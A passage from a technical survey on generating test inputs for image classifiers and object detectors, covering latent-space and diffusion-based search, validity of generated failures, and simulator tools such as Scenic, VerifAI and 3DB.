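The search is meant to reduce |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two confidences. This value is 0.89 for confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, and 0.02 for confidences of 0.48 and 0.46.

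Choosing a target class keeps the search from drifting away from the original class. On ten ImageNet classes, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 59% of SINVAD's images but only 7% of Mimicry's. However, an image that makes the classifier equally confident in two classes does not necessarily reveal an error, because equal confidence is sensible if the picture really is half car and half truck.

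### Aiming at improbable images

SINVAD and Mimicry do not specifically look for rare inputs. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, in *CIT4DNN*, designed a method that does, and it relies on the known distribution of the latent vectors. If each number in a vector z follows a standard bell curve, the probability density of the vector is proportional to

e^(−|z|²/2),

where |z| is its distance from the origin. Vectors far from the origin therefore have a low density. With only two latent numbers, the density at (3, 0) is 1.1% of the density at the origin, and 1% of random vectors lie more than 3.03 from the origin. A tester who wants unusual images can choose vectors from this outer region directly.

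CIT4DNN also tries to vary the images by using combinatorial interaction testing. This technique covers every combination of a few settings at a time, because covering every combination of all the settings would take too long. If a latent vector has ten numbers and the tester divides each into five ranges, there are almost 9.8 million complete combinations, but only 1,125 combinations of two ranges. Each test covers 45 of those, so a few dozen tests can cover them all.

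The method measures rarity against the generative model's training images, which may not match what a car meets on the road. The decoder was also trained on few examples from the outer region, so its images there are more likely to be poor. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) raises another objection, that rare inputs may not expose a network's weaknesses. This matters if the aim is to collect as many failures as possible, but a developer also learns something from a rare input that the network handles correctly.

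### From noise to an image

Newer methods use diffusion models, which usually produce better images of complex scenes. To train one, the computer takes an image x₀ and repeatedly adds a little random noise,

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + εₙ,

until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in these partly spoiled images. To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the predicted noise at each step. The early steps settle the rough layout and the later ones fill in the details. Many models also take a text prompt, which influences every step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, saves computing time by doing all this on a compressed version of the image and decoding the result at the end.

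Different starting noise leads to a different image, so a tester can search the noise in the same way as any other latent vector. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, did this with an evolutionary search, a method now known as GIFTbench. The search tries to reduce

fitness(x) = p(expected class) − p(most likely other class).

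If a classifier gives a picture of a truck 0.70 for "truck" and 0.20 for "bus", the fitness is 0.50. A negative fitness means the classifier has mislabelled the image. The search starts with 25 slightly different latent vectors and keeps the 10 with the lowest fitness. It makes new vectors by joining part of one of these to part of another and adding random noise, and it doubles the noise strength after any round without improvement.

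Maryam and colleagues ran this search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, using 100 starting images for each. People then judged which of the misclassified images were recognisable and which of those still showed the original class. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes:

| Images | Generative model | Misclassified | Also recognisable | Also still the original class |
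|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| Small colour photographs | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet pizzas | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Almost every usable starting image led to a misclassification with every generative model, but the share of genuine errors varied widely. With the diffusion model, 86% of the misclassified pizza images still showed pizza, but only 14% of the misclassified digit images still showed the original digit. Later comparative studies also found many invalid images, so a high misclassification rate alone is a poor reason to choose a generator.

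### HyNeA

An evolutionary search makes many random changes that have little effect on the system under test. A tester who has access to the network can calculate useful changes instead. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, do this with a VAE, and Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, do it with a diffusion model. The second method, HyNeA, works with detectors as well as classifiers. On street scenes it proceeds as follows:

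1. The diffusion model draws a scene from noise, guided by a text prompt and a map that shows where the road, cars and other objects should go. The tester checks that the detector finds an object of the chosen class, such as a cyclist.
2. HyNeA copies parts of the diffusion model into a side network. The diffusion model's own weights stay frozen, and only the side network can change. Its output passes through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the image.
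3. The side network receives the detector's output as an extra input, and the diffusion model draws the scene again.
4. The computer calculates a loss, which is lower when the detector's output is closer to a chosen wrong answer and when the image has changed less.
5. It traces the loss back through the detector and every denoising step to find out how each weight in the side network affects it, then adjusts those weights.
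6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the detector fails. The next test starts with a new scene and a new optimisation.

If F is a frozen layer, G is the matching layer of the side network and c is the signal derived from the detector's output, the layer turns its input z into

F(z) + γ·G(z + c),

where γ is the strength of the side network's influence, initially zero. The loss for a detector is

L = √(Σ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)²) + (1/D) Σ CE(y_d, t).

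The first term is the pixel distance between the new image x and the original x⁰. The second is the cross-entropy between the class scores y_d and the target t, averaged over D detections. It falls as the detector becomes more confident in the wrong answer. HyNeA uses only the five most confident detections because a detector can return thousands, and averaging over all of them would give each one too little influence.

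HyNeA resembles ControlNet, an earlier method that steers diffusion models with a side network. ControlNet learns from images paired with instructions, so a tester would need examples of the failures in advance. HyNeA doesn't need these examples because it learns from the detector's response to each new image.

Like DeepXplore, HyNeA uses gradients to find errors, but it changes how the model generates the image instead of editing the pixels directly. This makes natural-looking changes more likely but does not guarantee them. The side network has many adjustable weights, and the loss favours small changes to the image, so the search could still produce something close to an adversarial pattern. Repeating the test with small variations of the scene, as described earlier, would help rule this out.

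### The driving experiment

Weissl and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a 2023 member of the YOLO family, on street scenes. They chose five object classes and generated ten tests per class with each method, making 50 for HyNeA and 50 for a version of GIFTbench that they had adapted to detectors. The average results were:

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Detector evaluations per test | 5.7 | 232 |
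| Time per test | 113 s | 175 s |

The misclassification rate is the share of YOLOv8's five most confident detections whose class changed. It does not measure the share of street scenes on which the detector would fail or the share of objects it missed. Because the detector proposes many boxes, several of the five could surround the same car, and a pedestrian outside the top five is not counted.

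HyNeA needed about 40 times fewer evaluations than GIFTbench but took only a third less time. Each HyNeA evaluation took about 20 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for GIFTbench, because tracing the loss back through the whole image-generation process is slow. The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 112 seconds for HyNeA. GIFTbench also has the advantage of needing only the detector's outputs, not its gradients.

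A more serious problem is that the generated image may no longer contain the original objects. HyNeA evaluates the detector by comparing its output on the generated image with its output on the original scene, as in metamorphic testing. If the diffusion model gradually turns a cyclist into a bush, the detector should stop reporting a cyclist, but HyNeA counts this as a failure.

The limit on image change does little to stop small objects from disappearing. Suppose a cyclist covers 1% of the image and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Replacing the cyclist with background might change those pixels by 0.3 on average. In an image with N pixels, the distance is then about √(0.01N × 0.3²) = 0.03√N, the same as if every pixel had changed by 0.03. The loss therefore penalizes removing the cyclist no more than a barely visible change in brightness across the whole image.

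### What people saw in the images

Human raters can check whether the object has survived. Weissl and colleagues showed people generated ImageNet images and asked whether the original object was still present and how realistic the image looked:

| Method | Original label preserved | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, and both papers have the same lead author. GIFTbench's 46% is less certain because it comes from only four images. The survey used two sets of images, each with one image per class and method, and GIFTbench covered only two of the ten classes. The 20 people whose answers counted agreed only moderately, scoring 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

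People rated only the ImageNet images, most of which show one main object such as a goldfish or a pizza. If labels were preserved at the same rate in the driving scenes, about 11 of HyNeA's 50 driving failures would not be genuine, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

The researchers judged the driving images with automatic scores. One score, FID, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and on ImageNet it correlated well with people's ratings of realism (0.82). But a street scene can still look realistic after a cyclist has disappeared from it, so a developer who wants to use these failures would have to look at the images or have someone label them.

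### Changing one feature at a time

A failing image from HyNeA or GIFTbench differs from the original in many ways, so it does not show which change caused the failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) addresses this with DETECT, a tool that uses StyleGAN's internal channels. Each channel tends to control one visible feature, such as the shape of glasses or the brightness of the light.

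The StyleGAN used in DETECT has 9,088 channels, too many to test one by one on every image. DETECT uses gradients to select the channels that most affect the network under test, changes each separately and records any change that reduces the network's score by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after the change and classifies the altered feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For example, a network that detects glasses should change its output when the glasses are removed, but not when the eyebrows are altered.

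Chen and colleagues compared two such networks, which classified 99.7% and 99.2% of test images correctly. Of the channels that often had a strong influence, 65% were relevant to glasses in the first network but only 41% in the second. So two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how much they rely on irrelevant features, and a developer would not notice this from the test score.

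The researchers also ran DETECT on YOLOv8 as a car detector. YOLOv8's confidence fell when they changed colour saturation, contrast or a bronze tint. They left out the relevance check here because their generator draws only cars and they assumed no change would stop the object from being a car. This assumption is reasonable for a tint but less so for a large change in shape.

DETECT took 3.2 seconds per car test, compared with 51 seconds for Mimicry, and altered the images much less. But Mimicry's images came closer to the point where the detector's answer changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector is robust enough that changing its answer requires coarser changes than altering a single feature. Changing one feature at a time can also miss failures that need a combination of conditions, such as the rain and dusk in the cyclist example.

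### Searching by description

A developer can act more easily on a description such as "flies on flowers" than on a folder of failed images. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, search for such descriptions with a text-to-image model and a captioning model, which describes images in words. They tested a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, in these steps:

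1. Generate many images from a simple caption, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. Collect the images that the classifier gets wrong and group those that look alike and received the same wrong label.
3. Have the captioning model describe the images in a group, and combine the sentences that fit the whole group best.
4. Generate new images from this longer caption and measure how often the classifier fails on them.
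5. Shorten the caption, keeping the words that raise the failure rate.

Step 4 tests whether the description predicts failure. Without it, a phrase could appear in many captions of failed images simply because it is common in all captions. The table shows how adding one sentence changed the rate of a particular error:

| Object and wrong label | Added sentence | Error rate before | Error rate after |
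|---|---|---|---|
| Fly labelled as a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish labelled as a chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat labelled as a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Measuring such low rates takes many images, 4.3 million for the plain crayfish caption alone. The text-to-image model also draws the wrong object for about 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. For example, an image generated from a caption describing a salt shaker with a slice of lemon showed the lemon but no salt shaker. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be the text-to-image model's errors.

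Confirmation on other images is therefore important. With a different generator, DALL·E 2, the classifier labelled none of 30 plain flies as bees but 9 of 30 flies on flowers. Wiles and colleagues then used an image search to find 30 real photographs for each description. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees and four of the crayfish with nets as fences, but made neither error on the plain flies or the crayfish without nets. These results point in the expected direction but are weak evidence. Even if nets made no difference, all four crayfish errors would fall in the same group by chance about 11% of the time.

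The automatic search also missed a better description. When the researchers tried a Persian cat walking in the snow, the classifier labelled it a snow leopard about five times as often as it did for a cat against a green background. A caption built from generated failures can only include conditions that the generator drew.

A tester could apply the method to a detector by checking whether its output includes the object named in the caption. The caption does not give the object's exact position, so someone would still have to draw a box around the object to reveal a localisation error. Other tools look for descriptions shared by errors on photographs that a developer already has. This avoids badly generated images but finds errors only in conditions that someone has photographed.

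### Scenes the model does not draw

All these methods depend on what the generative model can generate. Wiles and colleagues mention an ImageNet photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, a scene that a text-to-image model would almost never produce if asked for "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower". A tester can request that scene explicitly, but has to think of it first.

The generative model may also fail to follow the prompt. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) found that text-to-image systems often ignored negation, quantities and spatial relations. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that exploit these weaknesses, such as one describing a shelf with a few books and one describing a shelf with many, and the systems made errors on 80% of the pairs. Image generators have improved since then, but the prompt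 alone is still not a reliable label, since a prompt for a child partly hidden behind a van may produce a child standing beside the van.

The generator and the system under test can also have the same gaps in their training data. Maryam and colleagues trained or adapted each generator on images from the collection used to train the classifier. If neither network was trained on images of overturned trucks, the search is unlikely to produce one. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from generators trained on larger and more varied collections. Testers can also create a particular situation with driving simulators or with world models, which generate how a traffic scene develops.

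These methods also cannot estimate how often a failure occurs in use. HyNeA keeps changing each image until the detector fails, so its misclassification rate of 1.00 measures how often the search succeeds. Wiles and colleagues measure failure rates on randomly generated images, but these can differ greatly from the rates on real images. Their classifier failed on 0.48% of generated images of flies but on 8% of the fly images in ImageNet's test set, probably because the generator produces mostly typical, clearly visible flies.

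Generators can also produce too many unusual objects. About 1 crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9% of their generated crayfish images. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each failure on a blue crayfish as about 1/900 of a failure. This correction is possible because biologists have estimated how common blue crayfish are. To apply it to a half-hidden cyclist in the rain at dusk, a developer would first have to measure how often that scene occurs on the road.

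## Whether a generated failure is a genuine one

Many of the failures that test input generators report are not real errors. To find out which are, a tester has to ask whether a person can recognise what the image shows, whether it still shows what its original label says, and whether a camera could record it in use. An image can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Generated image | Recognisable | Original label still right | Could occur in use |
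|---|---|---|---|
| A truck turned into a jumble of wheels, road and sky | No | No | No |
| A handwritten 5 altered into a 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A truck hanging upside down in mid-air | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever |
| An overturned truck at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a generator alters an image of a 5 until it looks like a 6. A classifier that labels it 6 is correct, but the test wrongly records an error because the expected label is still 5. The image is a valid input, because a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain, but the change did not preserve its original label. Validity also differs from realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog can look fake and still plainly show a dog.

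### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people examine images that had each caused an apparent error in a classifier. The images came from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models, and DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline and moves its control points.

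Each generator made 100 images from handwritten fives, 100 from photographed house numbers showing a five, and 20 from ImageNet pictures of pizza. DeepJanus skipped the pizzas because the researchers found no suitable outline for complex photographs. Two people chose a class for each image or said that it showed none, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed. In the table, "label kept" is a share of the valid images:

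| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Pizza: valid | Pizza: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

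On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Most of SINVAD's images looked like real house numbers, but few of them still showed a five. The percentages may differ for other classes, because the study used only one class per dataset. The house-number images were also small and blurred, and the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of them.

Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because it can move anywhere in the latent space, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested a similar limit on handwritten digits. Human assessors judged 11 of 25 failures (44%) generated without the limit to be valid examples of their class, compared with 80% at the best setting. But such a limit also keeps images closer to typical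 ones, which is a drawback when looking for rare inputs.

### From reported failures to genuine ones

If a generator reports N failures, a share v of them are valid and a share ℓ of the valid ones keep their label, the number of genuine failures is about N · v · ℓ. For 1,000 reported failures on house numbers, the rates in the table give

- SINVAD: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.09 = 81
- DeepXplore: 1,000 × 0.77 × 0.79 ≈ 608.

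SINVAD would have to report about 7.5 times as many failures as DeepXplore to find the same number of genuine ones. The figure of 81 is uncertain because people agreed on only 74% of SINVAD's house numbers. It falls to about 60 if none of the disputed images are genuine failures and rises to about 320 if all of them are.

The share of generated images that keep their correct label has to be measured among the failures, not among all generated images. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that describes a photograph in words, has a language model change details such as colour or weather, and redraws the picture with a diffusion model that follows the original outlines. In a random sample of 300 redrawn ImageNet pictures, all but one kept their label (99.7%). Among 100 pictures that a classifier got wrong, only 82.7% kept it. A lower share among the failures is to be expected,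 because a picture that has lost its label is likely to count as an error. The paper used the lower figure to reduce its average failure rate from 47.0% to 38.9%.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile, however. The classifier got 53% of all the redrawn pictures wrong. If 17.3% of those misclassified pictures no longer matched their label, then at least 9% of all the pictures didn't match. That would be about 28 in a sample of 300, but people found only one. The surveys used different types of question, which may explain part of the difference.

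A tester can estimate how many failures are genuine by inspecting a random sample of them, rather than relying on rates from other studies. If a test generates 1,000 failures and 150 of a sample of 200 are genuine, then about 750 of the 1,000 are genuine, give or take 60.

### Validators based on reconstruction error

Inspecting images takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the check for validity. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both use a VAE in the same way:

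1. Train the VAE on the images used to train the classifier.
2. Have it compress each image and draw it again, and measure how far the copy differs from the original. This difference is the reconstruction error.
3. Choose a threshold that nearly all familiar images stay below.
4. Reject any generated image whose error is above the threshold.

SelfOracle sets the threshold from the training images alone. DAIV also uses unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the training images.

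On average the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. This is a poor result, because people considered most of the images valid, and a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. SelfOracle rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including every one that people could read. Among the other images, it rejected none that people found invalid.

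Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture, including some from SINVAD in which people saw no real object. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE had learned to redraw the edges, textures and patches of colour found in almost any photograph, so even a meaningless jumble of these pieces has a low reconstruction error. With DeepXplore's digits, each validator rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people could read, because the background was no longer pure black, and accepted all 18 that people could not read.

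Such validators are poorly suited to rare inputs. A photograph of an overturned truck is useful to a tester because the training images contain nothing like it, but a validator may reject it for the same reason. Nor is a low reconstruction error evidence that the label is still right, since a VAE trained on digits reconstructs a clear 6 well even if the 6 was made by altering a 5 and is still labeled 5.

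In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) got better results by comparing each edited image with its original. They used photographs of power-line equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Trained labellers looked for distortions and spurious objects, and experts then checked that defects such as cracked insulators were still visible. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 images were valid.

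Their tool calculates 13 similarity measures for each pair of images, and a simple classifier uses these to judge whether the edit is valid. The tool refers doubtful pairs to a person. When people labelled 19.5% of the images, 96% of all decisions were correct, counting every human decision as correct. About 5% of the automatic decisions were therefore wrong.

For simple changes such as blur or frost, a tester can instead set a limit in advance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used about 2,000 participants to measure how much an image can change before people become worse at recognising a car in it. They score the change from 0 to 1 by how much visual information the image has lost. For frost, they require that a network's accuracy not fall as long as the change is at most 0.84. They define the rule for detectors too but tested it only on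 classifiers, and the scale does not suit edits that redraw or insert objects.

### How invalid images inflate scores

Invalid images can make a test set look more thorough than it is. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) applied a VAE validator to images of digits and house numbers generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. It classed 42% of them as invalid on average. In one classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 neurons (69.2% coverage), and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 42 (80.8%). Across all tools, classifiers and coverage criteria, the invalid images reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of cases.

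The 42% figure is less reliable because no person checked the images. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with another generative model, that model rejected every digit from DLFuzz. But in Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed.

Failure rates can mislead in the same way. Mzoughi and colleagues compared SINVAD with DeepHunter, DeepFault (which targets neurons linked to errors) and AdvGAN (which uses a GAN to alter images). On ImageNet, SINVAD had a failure rate of 100%, but its images were invalid, and some were completely black. DeepFault caused errors from 43% of the original images and DeepHunter from 34%. DeepHunter's images stayed closest to their originals.

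However, methods that produce more failures do not always produce worse images. On digits, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate, 99.1%, and the smallest visible changes. The researchers measured these changes with an automatic visual similarity score, which does not show whether the original label is still correct, because a small change can turn a 5 into a 6.

### When the label is a set of boxes

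Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the human ratings of HyNeA's images also covered only ImageNet pictures. For a detector, the label is a list of boxes, and an edit can make any of them wrong:

| What the edit did | Error the test wrongly records |
|---|---|
| Removed a pedestrian or hid them completely | Missed object |
| Added a car without adding a box | Background mistaken for an object |
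| Moved or resized a cyclist | Badly placed box |
| Turned a truck into a bus | Wrong class |

An edit is more likely to make at least one label wrong when an image contains more objects. If an edit preserves each object with 97% probability, independently of the others, it preserves all ten objects in a street scene only 74% of the time. Testers should therefore measure label preservation for each object rather than for each image.

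Even a small change in an object's size can make a correct detection count as an error. Suppose an edit shrinks a pedestrian to 80% of the original height and width without moving the centre. A perfect box around the new figure has an IoU of 0.64 with the old box, so it would fail seven of COCO's ten thresholds. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) shows that image editors make such changes. When asked to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, they also altered the viewpoint and the size and outlines of objects elsewhere in the picture.

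Baresi and colleagues asked people whether objects were still present in 100 redrawn driving scenes. Among the images with a clear majority answer, vehicles remained in all 24 scenes that had contained them, but pedestrians remained in only 11 of 13. The network under test, which labels every pixel, made 34% more errors on pedestrians in the redrawn scenes. Some of these errors may have occurred because the pedestrians were no longer there, and 13 scenes are too few to correct for this.

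A tester can draw new boxes after the edit. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which adds camouflage to pictures of vehicles, a second detector draws the boxes and people correct them. The researchers also discard pictures with invented, deformed or merged vehicles. Without the human check, a camouflaged vehicle that both detectors miss would have no box, and the test would not record the miss.

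### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can compare an edited scene with its original and answer questions about both. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used three such models to judge driving photographs with fog, rain, snow or darkness added by software. The models were to accept an image only if the new conditions looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

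They accepted 94.8% of the images from the best AI editor, Qwen, but only 26.3% from the best program with fixed rules. Two-thirds of the rejections of Qwen's images were only for changes to the scene's content, while rejections of the rule-based images were nearly always only for looking artificial. An artificial-looking fog filter may therefore be safer when the bounding boxes must stay correct.

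The judges often disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43.8% of the edited images and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 75.9%. Together they rejected 6.7% of real rain photographs and 8.3% of real snow photographs, though some of these may have shown little rain or snow. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human judgments, so the judges' error rate on this task is unknown.

Other studies from 2026 did make that comparison. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a model agreed with a human annotator on 88% of generated images about whether an object was intact and what colour it was, but on only 72% about how many objects there were. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), agreement on 117 questions about generated images rose from 68.4% to 91.5% when the model had to base its answer on specific evidence in the picture. The four models tested in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) never mistook a real photograph for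 a synthetic one, but they recognised only 32% to 58% of the synthetic images as synthetic.

As with metamorphic relations, when few reported failures are genuine, even a fairly accurate check can accept more false failures than genuine ones. Suppose a model correctly judges 88% of genuine failures and 88% of false ones. If 81 of 1,000 reported failures are genuine, as in the SINVAD example, the model accepts 71 genuine failures and 110 false ones.

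### Whether the scene could occur

A recognisable picture with correct boxes can still show something that never happens on a road. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving scenes, measures plausibility separately. People who didn't know which pictures were real gave 250 synthetic images an average of 4.31 out of 5 for realism and 4.47 for physical plausibility. Real photographs scored slightly higher. The synthetic images had already passed a human review, so the ratings don't show how plausible a generator's unfiltered output is.

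A scene can also be rated highly plausible and still be rare. People could reasonably give the highest rating to both a truck on its side and a cyclist in the rain, although cyclists in the rain are far more common on the road.

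## Building rare scenes in simulators and sensor data

When an image editor adds a cyclist to a street photograph, someone has to check that the cyclist is there and draw a box around them. A driving simulator removes most of that work. The tester sets the parameters of a scene, such as the positions and angles of the vehicles, the weather and the time of day, and the simulator renders the picture. The simulator also records the position of every object, so the correct boxes can be computed from that record.

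To turn that record into boxes, the simulator uses the geometry of a camera. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears at

u = f·X/Z, v = f·Y/Z,

measured from the centre of the image. The simulator projects an object's outline in this way and takes the smallest rectangle around it. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at a distance of 20 metres.

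A simulator can compute an exact box even for a child completely hidden behind a van, so the existence of a box doesn't mean that a detector should have found the object. The tester therefore needs a rule for how much of an object must be visible before a miss counts as an error, and the number of errors depends on that rule.

### Scenic: writing a scene as a program

Choosing every parameter at random produces poor tests. If a program places 12 cars at random, some face sideways and others occupy the same space, as Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, point out. In their programming language, Scenic, a tester describes a type of scene and leaves the details to chance. A simplified program for a partly hidden car looks like this:

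```
ego = Car
front = Car visible
Car beyond front by (Range(1.25, 2.75), Range(4, 10))
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera, and the second puts another car in its view. The third line adds a car 4 to 10 metres behind that one, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 metres to the side so that part of it still shows. Unless the program says otherwise, cars stand on the road and face in the direction of traffic. Testing then proceeds as follows:

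1. Scenic draws a random value from each range.
2. It discards the scene if it breaks a requirement, for example if a car does not fit on the road.
3. The simulator renders the scene.
4. The tester runs the detector and compares its boxes with the true ones.

Scenic may have to discard several hundred scenes before it finds a valid one, but this takes only a few seconds.

Fremont and colleagues rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested SqueezeDet, a detector for driving. They first trained it on 4,000 general scenes with one to four cars. At noon in sunshine, its precision was 85.7% and its recall 94.3%. At midnight in rain, its precision fell to 72.8% and its recall to 92.8%. The detector still found nearly all the cars, but a larger share of its boxes were wrong. The test changed both the time of day and the weather, so it does not show which caused the drop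 in precision.

In the main experiment, they trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images that other researchers had captured while the game's own software drove around at random. They then replaced 250 of these images (5%) with Scenic images of overlapping cars and trained it again. The table gives averages over eight training runs:

| Training images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, ordinary scenes | Recall, ordinary scenes |
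|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving only | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| With 5% overlapping cars | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, and the results on ordinary scenes hardly changed. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the rise in precision is about 2.5 times its standard error, while the rise in recall could easily be due to chance. The same Scenic program produced the extra training images and the test images of overlapping cars, so the gain may be smaller for cars that overlap in other ways. All the images came from the game, so the experiment does not show whether the detector improved on real photographs.

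### VerifAI: searching for the parameters that fail

Scenic alone keeps drawing scenes from the same distribution, regardless of how the detector performs on them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit of the same name that can use earlier results to choose the next scene. The toolkit searches the scene's parameters instead of the pixels, which makes the problem far smaller. Each car needs two numbers for position and one for angle, so two cars need six numbers, whereas a 1920 × 1200 colour image has 6.9 million.

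One of VerifAI's search methods, cross-entropy sampling, gradually shifts the distribution towards values on which the detector performs poorly. If the tester starts with cars 20 to 40 metres away and the detector's lowest confidences all occur between 33 and 38 metres, the next batch will contain more cars at those distances. VerifAI also offers samplers that ignore earlier results. Dreossi and colleagues recommend these for collecting varied failures, because a guided search tends to return many similar ones.

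VerifAI stores the failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each parameter. If the same value keeps appearing in a column, that value may be part of the cause.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. VerifAI varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. This revealed that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. Poor contrast between the cones and the car probably caused the failure, which a tester who varied only the cones would have missed.

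### Tracing the cause of a failure

A simulator can also repeat a failed scene with one thing changed. Fremont and colleagues started from an image of a single car that SqueezeDet had reported as three cars. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and generated 150 images from each:

| What changed | Precision |
|---|---|
| The car's model and colour | 80.3% |
| Small changes in its position, angle and colour | 62.8% |
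| The background | 50.5% |

A higher precision means the change removed more of the false boxes. The car's model and colour therefore seemed to matter most and the background least. Further variations showed that the failure also depended on the viewing angle and the car's distance from the camera.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the general training images with new scenes generated from a description of the failure's cause, cars close to the camera. Precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image, precision dropped to 78.7%.

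*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a more general tool for such experiments. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings and chooses what may vary, such as the pose, background, zoom, texture or lighting. 3DB renders the combinations, runs the network on them and shows how accuracy depends on each factor. It supports detectors, but the published experiments use ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier.

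In one experiment, the classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it had learned to associate mugs with coffee, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain some. They rendered the mug from many viewpoints with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all the mixtures for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket". Only the liquid differed between renderings from the same viewpoint, so it must have caused the change. In ordinary photographs, the lighting and background would have differed as well.

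3DB can also reveal failures that depend on two factors. The classifier usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Averaging over all backgrounds would have hidden this.

### Covering combinations of conditions

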